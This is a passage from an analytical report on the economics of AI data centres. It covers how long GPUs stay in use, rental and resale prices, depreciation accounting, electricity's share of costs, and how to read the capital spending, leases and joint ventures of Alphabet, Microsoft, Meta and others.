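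Replacement records are a better measure. Zeoli cites NCSA, a US supercomputing centre, which replaced 0.36% of the A100 GPUs and 0.82% of the newer H100s in its Delta cluster per year. It replaced only six GPUs in total, and the H100 rate is based on about two of them over 146 days, so the true rate could be several times higher. Even at 3% a year, more than 80% of the GPUs would still be working after six years. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, only 0.4% of 27,756 V100s had a serious memory error in five and a half years of heavy use.

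The operator of the French supercomputer Jean Zay runs GPUs intensively for five to six years and then keeps them in lighter use for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). But a public research centre doesn't have to compete for paying customers, so its practice doesn't show how long GPUs stay profitable.

#### Rental prices

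For a commercial owner, a chip's life ends when it no longer earns more than it costs to run. Economists measure economic depreciation as the rate at which an asset's rental value falls with age, a definition that *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) applies to AI models. It works for chips as well. Zeoli collected these prices for renting one H100:

| Date | Price per hour | Type of rental |
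|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | over $8.00 | Not specified |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Spot |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| September 2026 | $2.75 | Spot |

Spot rentals are short-term and usually cost more than contracts, so only rows of the same type are comparable. Spot prices fell 42% between mid-2024 and September 2026, while contract prices rose 38% in the five months to March 2026. Burry's critics mostly cite the recent rise. Carmen Li, founder of the price-tracking company Silicon Data, said in an interview covered by Duprey that some older GPUs were getting more expensive to rent even as new generations arrived.

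The A100 has a longer price record. Amazon's cloud business charged $4.10 an hour for one in 2020, and six years later it rents for $1.02–1.58, which Zeoli calculates as a decline of 18% a year. That may overstate the decline, because the first figure is Amazon's list price and the later ones may come from cheaper sellers. Running an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour, with 5 cents for power and 36 cents for data-centre space. Even at $1.02, the rent would have to fall another 61% before the owner lost money by keeping the GPU on, which would take nearly five more years at 18% a year. CoreWeave signed a contract in August 2026 to rent out A100s until 2029.

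This is strong evidence against a three-year life for the A100, but weaker evidence about chips that companies are buying today, because current rents reflect a shortage. Nvidia's Colette Kress told investors in August that its computing was "fully utilized across every cloud we serve" and that supply would stay tight until at least the end of the company's 2028 fiscal year, though Nvidia has an interest in persuading customers that its chips hold their value. Duprey, who thinks the rental data undercuts Burry, points out that Vera Rubin's arrival could ease the shortage and reduce demand for older chips.

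Scarce power could also shorten the time a chip stays in use. If a site has no spare power capacity, installing a new rack means switching off old ones. An old GPU may cover its running costs and still be worth removing, because a new one would earn more from the same electricity.

#### Resale prices

*DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of building servers from second-hand GPUs, used eBay listings to measure how GPU prices changed after release. By March 2026, a V100 from 2018 sold for $60, 99.4% below its original price, and an A100 from 2020 sold for $1,900, 84.2% below.

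A six-year life was not too long for the V100 or the A100, although the V100 figure seems to support Burry. The V100 was nearly eight years old, so a company using a six-year schedule would already have written its value down to zero. The A100 was almost six years old. On the same schedule, about $330 of its roughly $12,000 price would have remained in the accounts, much less than the $1,900 a buyer would pay.

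The study also found that GPUs lose value at an increasing rate as they age, so a chip with a good resale price at four years may not have one at eight. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) adds that the market for used AI chips is thin and that prices swing with shortages, so any one month's listings can be misleading.

#### Whether the accounts are right

Rajgopal argues that old chips that still work don't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment was worthwhile. A company can choose a sensible useful life for its chips and still earn less than its investors could have earned elsewhere.

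Chips can be worth less than their book value even if the company hasn't written them down. Under US accounting rules, a company writes equipment down only if the total undiscounted cash it expects from the equipment is less than the book value. Suppose a group of chips has a book value of $20 million and will bring in $7 million a year for three more years. The total is $21 million, so the company doesn't write them down. At an 8% cost of capital, though, that income is worth only $18 million today.

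Zeoli accepts the six-year life but objects to equal annual depreciation because GPUs earn most of their money early. An H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage, would have earned about $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. If it then earns about $12,000 a year, half of its six-year income arrives in the first two years. Equal depreciation is $6,667 a year, which is 21% of that income in the first year and 56% in the last, so reported profit is high while the chip is new.

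This matters more when a company is growing fast, because most of its chips are new. Zeoli estimated that depreciation equals 31% of the cash generated by a fleet growing by 50% a year and 40% for one that isn't growing. Fast growth therefore makes profit margins look about nine points higher, even if every chip lasts exactly six years. Lenders seem to share the concern about timing, since loans secured on GPUs usually require repayment within three to five years.

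According to Rajgopal, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, answered the critics at a conference in November 2026 by saying that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. That is plausible, since better software lets the same chip serve more users. But it improves new chips too, and rents depend partly on how old and new chips compare.

Burry is probably wrong if he is claiming that GPUs become useless after two or three years. It is less clear whether profits are overstated, because GPU rental prices could fall quickly once supply catches up. A chip life of about five years, the figure Epoch AI uses, seems reasonable as a central case for estimating electricity's share. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that companies replace chips every four years.

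The falling rents also mean that electricity's share isn't constant over a site's life. The annualisation formula gives equal yearly charges, but an owner who rents out chips at falling prices has to recover more of the cost early. If rents fall at a rate d each year, the first year's charge becomes:

first-year charge = price × (r + d) / (1 − ((1 − d) / (1 + r))^n)

With an 8% cost of capital, an 18% yearly fall in rents and a six-year life, the annual charge for IT equipment falls from 32% of its price in the first year to 12% in the sixth. For the site in Epoch AI's model, which has $26 billion of IT equipment, electricity therefore rises from 5–6% of annual cost in the first year to 11% in the sixth. Electricity's share of the A100's rent has also risen. Five cents of power per hour is 3–5% of the hourly rent today, and was about 1% of the $4.10 rent in 2020 if power cost the same then.

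### Why power can be a bottleneck when it is cheap

Electricity's low share of annual cost is one reason companies compete so hard for it. A project can't run without power, but an expensive power contract is unlikely to stop one, because doubling the price of electricity raises the yearly cost of Epoch AI's site by only 7%.

If the IT equipment at Epoch AI's site sits without power for five weeks, the owner loses about as much as it would spend on electricity in a year. Owners try to avoid this loss by taking delivery of the chips only when the building is nearly ready, but they still lose income while the site waits for power.

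Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated this loss for a 100-megawatt US data centre. The site would earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Even if it never dropped below full load, its electricity at 7.5 cents would cost about $5.5 million a month, so one month's revenue could pay for three years of power. They modelled the site over 12 years, with a value after costs of about $10 billion, and compared different setbacks:

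| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Three-month delay | $178m |
| Six-month delay | $353m |
| One-year delay | $543m |
| Electricity price up 50% | $221m |
| Electricity price doubled | $441m |

A one-year delay costs far less than a year's revenue because the model postpones most of the income and the chip purchases rather than cancelling them. The three-month delay costs more per month than the one-year delay, partly because the model groups cash flows by year. The comparison between a year's delay and a doubled electricity price is therefore approximate, and both figures depend on a rental price of $10 an hour that may not last. But the estimated gap would have to be very wrong to change the practical conclusion, since a six-month delay already costs more than a 50% rise in the electricity price.

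Paying more for electricity, even twice the usual price, doesn't always get a data centre connected sooner, because the operator still has to wait for the equipment that delivers it. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues report average waits of more than two years in North America, compared with one year before the pandemic. Connecting a new power plant to the US grid also takes longer than it once did, with an average of five years in 2023, up from less than two in 2000–2007.

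Ostrovsky expects supply to catch up because companies that can afford the chips can probably afford the power, including on-site generation. xAI used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days.

Data centres could also partly shut down when demand on the grid peaks. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid could support another 76 gigawatts of demand if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% in this way. For Epoch AI's site, leaving 0.25% of capacity idle would waste about $21 million a year, which would be well worth the loss if it got the site connected even a few months earlier. Operators would first have to find ways to interrupt training runs and move users' requests to other sites without losing work.

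## What company accounts show about the split

Company accounts record actual spending, whereas cost models describe typical sites at assumed prices. But the accounts cover the whole company, so they mix AI sites with ordinary data centres, offices and, at Amazon, warehouses. Alphabet and Microsoft give a rough division between hardware and buildings on their quarterly earnings calls. For other companies, analysts must use the property note, the part of a financial report that lists assets by type at their original cost. No company discussed here has a separate category for accelerators, and none of the categories includes electricity.

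### Alphabet's servers and data centres

Alphabet gives a breakdown only for its spending on technical infrastructure. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of that spending went on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres, according to the earnings call Fitzgerald quotes. The earlier figures in the table come from Alphabet's *2025 q2 earnings call* (2025), *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* and *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), and from Fitzgerald's scoreboard for the second quarter of 2026.

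| Quarter | Total capex | Larger category | Smaller category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $22.4bn | Servers, about 67% | Data centres and networking, about 33% |
| Q4 2025 | $27.9bn | Servers, about 60% | Data centres and networking, about 40% |
| Q1 2026 | $35.7bn | Servers, about 60% | Data centres and networking, about 40% |
| Q2 2026 | $44.9bn | Servers, about 60% | Data centres and networking, about 40% |
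| Q3 2026 | $51.4bn | Servers and networking, about 65% | Data centres, about 35% |

Hardware's share of Alphabet's spending probably fell in the third quarter. The reported figure rose from 60% to 65%, but the second-quarter figure covered only servers, while the third-quarter figure also included networking. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt site, networking is about 18% of the cost of IT equipment. If Alphabet's proportion is similar, servers and networking together made up about 73% of its spending in the second quarter, so their share fell by eight points. Their share rose only if networking takes less than about 8% of Alphabet's hardware spending. Alphabet may pay less for its networks than a company that buys them from Nvidia, but 8% would be very low.

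The earlier drop in servers' share from two thirds to 60% is easier to interpret, because the categories stayed the same. If technical infrastructure's share of total capex didn't change, Alphabet's spending on servers grew by about 80% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its spending on data centres and networking grew by about 140%.

Construction schedules can also change the split from one quarter to the next. Alphabet's Anat Ashkenazi told an investor conference that faster construction can bring spending forward from a later year and delays can push it back (Alphabet, 2026). The company tries to have chips arrive only when a building is ready for them, so spending on a new site goes mostly to construction at first and mostly to hardware later.

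These percentages are shares of technical infrastructure, which Alphabet describes only as the "vast majority" of its capex. The rest includes other buildings and Waymo, its self-driving car business. If technical infrastructure was 95% of the $51.4 billion in capex, Alphabet spent $31.7 billion on servers and networking, or 62% of the total, and $17.1 billion on data centres. If it was 90%, servers and networking made up 59% of the total.

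At the same conference, Ashkenazi said that about 60% of the 2025 spending on technical infrastructure went on "chips". On the earnings call a month earlier, Alphabet had described the 60% share for the fourth quarter as "servers". That term is more accurate, because chips are only part of a server's cost and many of Alphabet's servers presumably do ordinary computing without accelerators. Treating the 60% as spending on AI chips would greatly overestimate that spending.

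The new grouping does help investors, because it separates hardware, which has a useful life of six years, from data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. That range is presumably wide because the category includes cooling and electrical equipment as well as buildings. Hardware accounts for 65% of third-quarter investment. If data-centre assets have an average useful life of 20 years, hardware will account for 86% of the yearly depreciation from that investment. With an average of 40 years, its share would be 93%.

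### Microsoft's short-lived assets

Microsoft divides all its capex into short-lived and long-lived assets. On its October 2025 earnings call, Microsoft (2025) said the short-lived assets were mainly GPUs and CPUs, bought partly to replace old servers and networking equipment. The category therefore covers more than processors, including hardware for ordinary cloud services. Long-lived assets, such as data-centre sites, are those the company expects to earn money from for at least 15 years.

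In the table, the figures for September 2025, December 2025 and June 2026 come from Microsoft's earnings calls (Microsoft; Microsoft (2026); Microsoft). Cailian Press reported the shares spent on short-lived assets for March and September 2026, and the September total. The March total of $31.9 billion is consistent with the 29% rise from the March quarter to the June quarter in Fitzgerald's scoreboard. The dollar amounts for each category are estimates because Microsoft gives only rounded shares, such as "roughly half".

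| Quarter ending | Capex | Short-lived share | Short-lived assets | Long-lived assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $34.9bn | about 50% | $17.5bn | $17.5bn |
| December 2025 | $37.5bn | about 67% | $25.0bn | $12.5bn |
| March 2026 | $31.9bn | about 67% | $21.3bn | $10.6bn |
| June 2026 | $41.0bn | about 67% | $27.3bn | $13.7bn |
| September 2026 | $45.2bn | about 75% | $33.9bn | $11.3bn |

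The jump from half to two thirds in a single quarter is partly due to leases. A finance lease adds the present value of all its future payments to capex in the quarter when it begins. Payments of about $1.2 billion a year for 15 years are worth roughly $10 billion today at an interest rate of 8%. If a company spends $20 billion on servers and $5 billion on construction every quarter, its short-lived share is normally 80%. In the quarter when this lease begins, the share drops to 57%, then returns to 80% the next quarter.

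Microsoft's finance leases, mainly for large data-centre sites, fell from $11.1 billion in the September 2025 quarter to $6.7 billion in the December quarter. That $4.4 billion drop explains most of the $5 billion fall in long-lived spending. If the September leases had also been $6.7 billion, the short-lived share that quarter would have been 57%, so the drop accounts for about seven of the 17 percentage points by which that share rose. The other ten come from buying $7.5 billion more hardware.

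Microsoft's quarterly figures are steadier without finance leases. Short-lived assets were then about 73% of capex in the quarter to September 2025, 81% in the quarter to December and 77% in the quarter to June 2026, when finance leases were $5.6 billion. These shares better reflect what Microsoft buys outright, but they are too high for a data centre as a whole because they exclude many of the buildings that house the hardware. A full-year average is safer. In the fiscal year to June 2026, Microsoft spent about $91 billion of its $145 billion of capex, or 63%, on short-lived assets.

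In the September 2026 quarter, Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets nearly doubled from a year earlier, while its total capex rose only 30%. Short-lived assets made up 75% of capex, but the July change in lease accounting raised that share by moving some buildings out of capex. If half of the $15 billion that Microsoft cut from its 2026 forecast because of the change belonged to that quarter, the share on the old basis would have been about 64%. The 75% share therefore isn't good evidence for Cailian Press's suggestion that Microsoft was giving priority to equipment that can earn revenue quickly, though the suggestion may be true.

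Microsoft does not say how its spending divides between GPUs and CPUs. Amy Hood listed GPUs first in October 2025 and January 2026 but CPUs first in July 2026, when she added that customers were using both AI and non-AI infrastructure. On the July call, Satya Nadella said CPUs were "just as important as GPUs" for running AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps. The change in order may mean that CPUs are becoming a bigger part of the total, but it is too weak a sign to base an estimate on.

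### The balance-sheet method

Property notes offer a way to check what executives say on calls, and the only way to estimate the split at companies that don't give one. For each type of asset, an analyst compares the gross value at the start and end of a period, using this identity:

closing gross property = opening gross property + additions − retirements

Additions are assets the company acquired, including those under finance leases. Retirements are assets it sold or scrapped, valued at their original cost.

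The method would be exact if companies published retirements by type of asset, but they usually don't. Analysts therefore use the growth in each category as a substitute for additions. This hypothetical company shows the error that results:

| | Servers | Buildings | Servers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | $60bn | $50bn | 55% |
| Additions | $20bn | $10bn | 67% |
| Retirements | $5bn | none | 100% |
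| Closing balance | $75bn | $60bn | 56% |
| Growth | $15bn | $10bn | 60% |

Servers made up two thirds of the company's capital spending but only 60% of the growth in its property. Property growth nearly always understates the share spent on servers, because companies scrap servers after several years and keep buildings for decades.

Epoch AI applied the method to Microsoft for the second half of 2025, when gross property grew by $68 billion, almost as much as in the whole previous year. IT equipment accounted for about $39 billion (57%) of the growth and buildings for $27 billion (39%). Land, improvements to rented premises, and furniture and other equipment made up the remaining 4%.

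Epoch AI took the figures from Microsoft's property note, which puts servers and network equipment in the same category as software. This includes only software that Microsoft developed for its own use, and Epoch AI found no mention of it on earnings calls as a cause of rising capex. The buildings category has no separate line for electrical or cooling systems, so it presumably includes most of that equipment, along with ordinary offices.

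The 57% figure understates IT equipment's share of the spending because of retirements, and Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of how much. The value of equipment that Microsoft had received but not paid for rose by about $16 billion over the period. Without retirements, gross property would have grown by about that much more than Epoch AI's measure of capex, which leaves out unpaid bills, but it grew by only $3 billion more. This implies retirements of about $13 billion and additions of about $81 billion. If everything Microsoft retired was IT equipment, then IT made up $52 billion of the additions, or 64%.

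Microsoft's earnings calls give a slightly lower figure for the same six months. The company reported $72.4 billion of capex, and the rounded shares it gave for short-lived assets imply that they made up about $42 billion, or 59%.

| Measure for July–December 2025 | Total | IT equipment | IT share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in gross property | $68bn | $39bn | 57% |
| Capex, with short-lived assets as IT | $72bn | $42bn | 59% |
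| Additions, if only IT was retired | $81bn | $52bn | 64% |

The totals of $72 billion and $81 billion ought to be closer. Microsoft's figures for capex, finance leases and cash payments imply only about $5 billion of unpaid equipment, compared with the $16 billion that Epoch AI found. If additions were $72.4 billion, retirements would be about $4 billion, and assigning them all to IT would put its share at 60%, almost the same as the share given on the calls. IT equipment's share was therefore probably around 60%, with 64% a reasonable upper estimate.

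Epoch AI considers growth in gross property a better guide than capex to how fast a company is expanding its AI infrastructure, because replacing old servers with new ones at the same price raises capex but not gross property. The measure is imperfect because replacements rarely cost the same as the originals. If a company scraps servers that cost $10 million and spends $30 million on new ones for the same room, gross property grows by $20 million even though the company hasn't added any space.

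### Why a company's share differs from its sites' share

The share of capital spending that Alphabet and Microsoft each spend on IT equipment is close to the two thirds in the engineering models. This only weakly supports those models, because a company's share also depends on how old its data centres are and how fast it is growing.

Suppose a company opens one gigawatt of new capacity each year at Epoch AI's prices, which are $26 billion for IT equipment and $12 billion for the facility. IT equipment makes up 68% of the cost of each site. The company also spends $8 billion a year on new servers for its existing buildings, so IT equipment accounts for $34 billion of its $46 billion in annual spending, or 74%. If it spends another $12 billion on buildings that will open in later years so that it can grow faster, that share drops to 59%.

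The cost of a site is the same throughout, so a company-wide share anywhere from 59% to 74% would fit the engineering estimate. Microsoft said in October 2025 that it planned to roughly double its data-centre footprint in two years. At that rate, it was probably paying for many buildings well before their servers arrived, which could explain why buildings made up as much as 39% of the growth in its property.

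### Meta, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave

The other large spenders don't regularly give a percentage on their earnings calls. Meta, for instance, said only that its capex in the second quarter of 2026 went on servers, data centres and network infrastructure. For these companies, the best place to start is the property note in their accounts. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft and Meta are the only hyperscalers that publish the note's breakdown every quarter, and the others publish it once a year.

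| Company | Category that contains the computers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Servers and network assets | Mixes AI hardware with servers for its social networks |
| Amazon | Equipment | Also includes machinery in warehouses |
| Oracle | Computer, network, machinery and equipment | Oracle rents most of its data-centre buildings |
| CoreWeave | Technology equipment | CoreWeave also rents most of its sites |

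Of the four companies, Meta reports the category closest to IT equipment as cost models define it, and its quarterly figures make it the easiest to follow. However, its reported capex isn't directly comparable with Microsoft's. Meta counts the principal it repays on finance leases, so a new lease raises its capex gradually over the following years instead of all at once.

For Amazon, the method can separate equipment from land and buildings, but not servers from conveyor belts and warehouse robots, so an analyst first has to estimate how much of the equipment belongs to the cloud business. Fitzgerald quotes Amazon as attributing the increase in its 2026 capex forecast, from about $200 billion to about $220 billion, to the higher cost of memory. Memory prices therefore added about 10% to a budget that also pays for warehouses and delivery equipment, so the percentage increase in server spending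 must have been larger.

Oracle's and CoreWeave's accounts can make computers look like a much larger share of the cost of AI than they are. If a company rents a finished data centre and fills it with its own servers, its purchases for that site are almost entirely IT equipment, because the costs of the building, cooling and transformers appear in the landlord's accounts. For a site with $26 billion of IT equipment and a $12 billion facility, IT equipment is 68% of the combined $38 billion, but close to 100% of the tenant's purchases and close to zero of the landlord's.

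The technology equipment figure in CoreWeave's accounts is probably the closest that any of these companies comes to a figure for AI hardware. Renting out AI computing is nearly CoreWeave's whole business, so an analyst doesn't have to remove much ordinary cloud hardware, or anything like Amazon's warehouses. The figure still combines accelerators with the servers and networks around them.

### Construction in progress

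All four companies also have a line called construction in progress, for assets that aren't ready to use. It can include servers as well as unfinished buildings. When a project is complete, the company moves the project's cost into the permanent categories. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft's note has no such line, so the method suits Microsoft better than most of its competitors.

At a company that is growing quickly, construction in progress can be large enough to hide the split. Suppose that over a year a company's servers grow by $30 billion, its buildings by $10 billion and its construction in progress by $20 billion. There are several ways to calculate the IT share:

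| Treatment of the $20bn | IT share of growth |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | 75% |
| Assume it is all buildings | 50% |
| Split it in the same proportion as the rest | 75% |
| Assume it is half servers and half buildings | 67% |
| Assume it is all servers | 83% |

Splitting unfinished assets in the same proportion as finished ones probably overstates servers' share, because a large building can take a year or two to complete, while servers usually go into use soon after they arrive. This method can understate servers' share when buildings are late and chips that have already been delivered can't be installed.

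Moving assets between categories can also make it look as though a company spent money when it didn't. If a $10 billion data centre opens in March, buildings rise by $10 billion that quarter and construction in progress falls by the same amount. An analyst who looks only at buildings would record $10 billion of new spending, most of which took place in earlier quarters. For a single category, the identity therefore needs another term:

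closing balance = opening balance + direct additions + transfers from construction in progress − retirements

Using several years of data reduces the problem, because most projects start and finish within the period. Some of the problem remains while spending keeps rising, because each year ends with more unfinished work than the last.

### From hardware to accelerators and power

To estimate accelerator spending from these accounts, an analyst needs at least two more ratios, which companies don't publish. For Microsoft's September 2026 quarter, the starting point is about $33.9 billion of short-lived assets. The analyst has to assume what share of that went into AI systems, and then what share of an AI system's cost is accelerators.

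If 80% of Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets went into AI systems, and accelerators were 60% of the cost of those systems, the company spent $16 billion on accelerators, or 36% of its capex. If the two shares were 60% and 50%, which is also plausible, it spent $10 billion, or 23%. Both estimates rely on the analysts' server price breakdowns for accelerators' share of system cost. The accounts do provide a ceiling, since Microsoft can't have spent more on accelerators than on all its short-lived assets.

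Some accelerators never appear in their designer's capex. Alphabet has begun to sell TPU systems to customers, who install them in their own data centres. Hardware made for sale counts as inventory, not property, so the 65% for servers and networking excludes it. It becomes capex only in the accounts of the customer who buys it. Alphabet named a build-up of this inventory as one reason for its negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

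None of these categories includes electricity bills. Alphabet said on its April 2026 call that higher depreciation and data-centre operating costs, including energy, would weigh on profits, but it didn't give an amount for energy.

None of these companies reports power equipment on its own line either. Substations and backup generators normally end up under data centres, buildings or construction in progress. In April, Alphabet raised its 2026 capex forecast by $5 billion to include investment connected with its purchase of Intersect, a developer of power plants and data centres. Any power plants that Alphabet builds through Intersect would most naturally be counted under data centres in its quarterly split. A rise in the data-centre share could then mean that Alphabet is building more data centres or buying power plants to supply existing ones.

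## Leases, joint ventures and payment timing

Reported capex leaves out some of the infrastructure a company uses, and more of its buildings than its chips. In the year to June 2026, short-lived assets made up 61% to 75% of Microsoft's capital spending, depending only on which leases an analyst counts.

Pension funds, property developers and other investors will often own data-centre buildings, which can earn rent for decades. Chips lose value much faster, so hyperscalers mostly buy their own. Accounting rules also make leased servers more likely than leased buildings to count as capex. A five-year lease on servers that last six years covers 83% of their life, which meets the usual 75% test for a finance lease, so Microsoft would include it in capex. A 15-year lease on a building with a 25-year life covers 60%, which falls short of the test.

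### Microsoft's longer building lives

When Microsoft assumed that a new data centre lasted 15 years, any lease of at least 11.25 years met the 75% test. The 25-year life it adopted in July 2026 raised the threshold to 18.75 years. New leases between those lengths are the most likely to drop out of capex. Many of Microsoft's leases are probably in that range, since its finance leases had an average of 13 years left in June 2026, according to its annual report.

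Until then, most of the company's leasing counted as capital spending. In the fiscal year to June 2026, it began $24.6 billion of finance leases and $4.6 billion of operating leases.

The next table shows how the resulting $15 billion cut in the calendar 2026 forecast affects the hardware share if two thirds of the original $190 billion was for short-lived assets, as in the first half of the year, and the entire cut came from spending on buildings.

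| | Old useful life | New useful life |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived assets | $127bn | $127bn |
| Long-lived assets | $63bn | $48bn |
| Total capex | $190bn | $175bn |
| Short-lived share | 67% | 72% |

Microsoft would buy the same hardware in both cases. The change applied only to the second half of the year, so its effect there is larger than the five or six percentage points for the full year. Microsoft had already spent $73 billion by the end of June, so the $15 billion came out of the remaining $117 billion. On the same assumptions, the short-lived share for the second half rises from 67% to 76%.

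If leases keep starting at that pace, the change will remove about $30 billion a year from capex. That is more than all the finance leases Microsoft began in fiscal 2026, so the company must have expected landlords to hand over many more buildings. Microsoft still has to pay rent on them, which comes to about $1.4 billion a year for $15 billion of 15-year leases at 4.5%, the average interest rate on its finance leases.

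The later cut to $170 billion came from late deliveries of outside capacity, not from accounting. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reported that capex in the September quarter was $45.2 billion, against a forecast of more than $50 billion. Late deliveries would reduce capex only if Microsoft had planned to count that capacity as capital spending, so at least some of it was presumably under finance leases. If the shortfall of about $5 billion was all buildings, short-lived assets would have made up about 68% of capex without the delays, rather than the 75% Microsoft reported.

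The lease change will also distort the balance-sheet method, because Microsoft includes finance leases in its property note but lists operating leases separately. In fiscal 2026, its gross property grew by $133 billion. Servers, network equipment and software accounted for 62% of that growth, and property under finance leases contributed $28.8 billion. If all the leased property was buildings and Microsoft had used operating leases instead, the 62% share would have been 80%.

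### Meta's joint ventures

Meta has moved two large data-centre projects into joint ventures with investment funds, which own 80% of each venture. Meta owns the other 20%, manages construction and will rent the finished sites from the ventures.

| | Hyperion, Louisiana | El Paso, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Main investor | Blue Owl | BlackRock |
| Expected cost | $27bn | $14bn |
| Meta's 20% | $5.4bn | $2.8bn |
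| Investor's 80% | $21.6bn | $11.2bn |
| Lease begins | 2029 | 2028 |

The start dates come from Fitzgerald, who was unsure whether Meta's 20% stake would appear in its capex. Companies normally record a minority stake as an investment rather than as property, which would exclude it from capex.

The Louisiana budget covers buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network infrastructure, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025). It doesn't list servers, so Meta will presumably buy them itself and include them in its capex. El Paso is a one-gigawatt campus, according to The Next Web's *Meta and BlackRock form a $14bn venture*. If the gigawatt refers to IT power, filling the campus would take about $26 billion of IT equipment at Epoch AI's typical price. IT equipment would then be 65% of the site's $40 billion cost, but 90% of Meta's own spending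 on the site, or 100% if Meta's stake in the venture doesn't count as capex.

The effect is smaller for Meta as a whole. The funds' combined $32.8 billion, spread over four years, is $8.2 billion a year, or about 6% of Meta's 2026 capex forecast. If hardware made up 65% of Meta's own capex, adding the funds' spending would lower that share to 61%.

Meta's leases are unusually short for buildings of this kind. TelecomTV's *Meta Announces Joint Venture with Funds Managed by Blue Owl Capital* describes the Louisiana contracts as operating leases with an initial term of four years and options to extend. Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* reports that the El Paso lease also starts at four years and can run to 20. Meta could therefore leave after four years, and the investors would have to find another tenant for a campus designed for Meta.

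To make that acceptable, Meta guaranteed part of the buildings' value. A residual value guarantee generally requires the tenant to make up the difference if the property is worth less than an agreed amount when the tenant leaves. In El Paso that amount starts at about $13 billion, 93% of the expected construction cost, and declines over time. Meta gave a similar guarantee for the Louisiana site, which Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) cites as one reason lenders competed to finance it. Meta keeps much of an owner's risk, even though most of the construction cost is not counted in its capex.

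Adding the full $14 billion for El Paso to Meta's capex would count some of it twice. Meta had already started building, and it agreed to contribute $2.3 billion of assets to the venture and receive $1 billion from BlackRock, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta to build $14B El Paso data center campus with BlackRock* (2026). Meta's earlier capex presumably includes those assets.

### Capacity rented from neoclouds

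A company that rents computing from a neocloud records the rent as an operating cost. The neocloud reports the chips as its own capital spending and often rents the building from someone else. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) lists CoreWeave, Nebius, IREN, Lambda and Nscale among Microsoft's suppliers.

Renting computing as a service, unlike renting only a building, keeps both the chips and the building out of the customer's capex. Suppose a hyperscaler builds one site at Epoch AI's typical prices, with $26 billion of IT equipment in a $12 billion facility, and then wants a second site of the same size.

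| How it gets the second site | Its capex for both sites | IT share |
|---|---|---|
| Buys everything | $76bn | 68% |
| Rents the building under an operating lease and buys the IT equipment | $64bn | 81% |
| Rents the computing as a service | $38bn | 68% |

Renting the computing removes more from the hyperscaler's capex but leaves the split unchanged. The missing $38 billion appears in the accounts of the neocloud and its landlord, so counting only the four or five largest companies understates the industry's spending. Adding the hyperscaler's rental payments to the neocloud's capex would count the same machines twice. Totals that combine AI developers with their cloud suppliers have the same problem.

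In practice the boundary is less clear, because a contract for particular machines can be a lease. A change of supplier can also move capex without changing how much computing the industry has. CNBC reported in November 2026 that Microsoft was reviewing its neocloud contracts, according to EconoTimes. If Microsoft stopped renting servers from a neocloud and bought the same number, its capex would rise, while the neocloud would still own its servers and could rent them to another customer.

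### Equipment received but not yet paid for

Companies often receive servers in one quarter and pay for them in the next. Most of the industry counts capex at payment, according to Epoch AI, while the equipment is added to gross property when it arrives. Microsoft's unpaid bills for property and equipment reached $26.7 billion in June 2026, up from $6.9 billion a year earlier. About $16 billion of that rise came in the second half of 2025.

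Unpaid bills probably make the hardware share look too low, the opposite of the effect of leases. The filings give no breakdown of the bills, but servers are expensive and arrive in large batches, so they probably make up most of the total. If Microsoft's fiscal 2026 capex left out the whole $19.8 billion increase in unpaid bills, and all of that was hardware, short-lived assets made up 67% of what it received, compared with 63% of its capex. The 67% is an upper limit, because Microsoft's capex seems to include some of these purchases.

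Capex falls short of deliveries only while the unpaid balance is growing. If the balance stays at $26.7 billion, Microsoft pays as much in old bills each quarter as it takes on in new ones, and capex matches deliveries. If the balance falls, capex will exceed deliveries until it stops falling.

### Leases signed but not begun

A lease enters the accounts when the landlord makes the building available, which may be years after the tenant signs. Until then, the tenant discloses the amount in a footnote. Sean (2026), in *Leases Not Yet Commenced*, added up these amounts for Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle, for a total of about $1.3 trillion.

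That total isn't comparable with a year's capex because it is the undiscounted sum of all future payments, some of them decades away. Microsoft had $329.1 billion of such leases in June 2026, due to start between fiscal 2027 and 2033. If it pays each one evenly over 15 years, their present value when they begin is about $236 billion at 4.5% interest. That is $34 billion a year if the start dates are evenly spread, close to the $30 billion a year that the useful-life change seems to remove from capex. This suggests that most of Microsoft's new data-centre leases could now stay out of capex.

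Microsoft's balance was $92.7 billion a year earlier. BTW Media points out that the increase differs from the value of new leases signed, because some older leases began during the year and left the balance. Some of the remaining contracts also depend on conditions that the parties haven't yet met.

Meta had $279 billion of leases that hadn't begun in June 2026, up from $183 billion in March, and signed about $68 billion more in July, according to BTW Media. The July leases run for 18 to 20 years, far longer than the initial terms in its joint ventures.

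In September 2026, Alphabet reported $152 billion of "pre-commencement leases and other obligations", some of which may not be leases. It also had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, but these include inventory and energy, so only some of that will become capital spending.

The leases are mostly for buildings that still need computers. When the leases begin, tenants will usually report the equipment as capex, even if the buildings are under operating leases, so hardware's share of reported capex is likely to keep rising.

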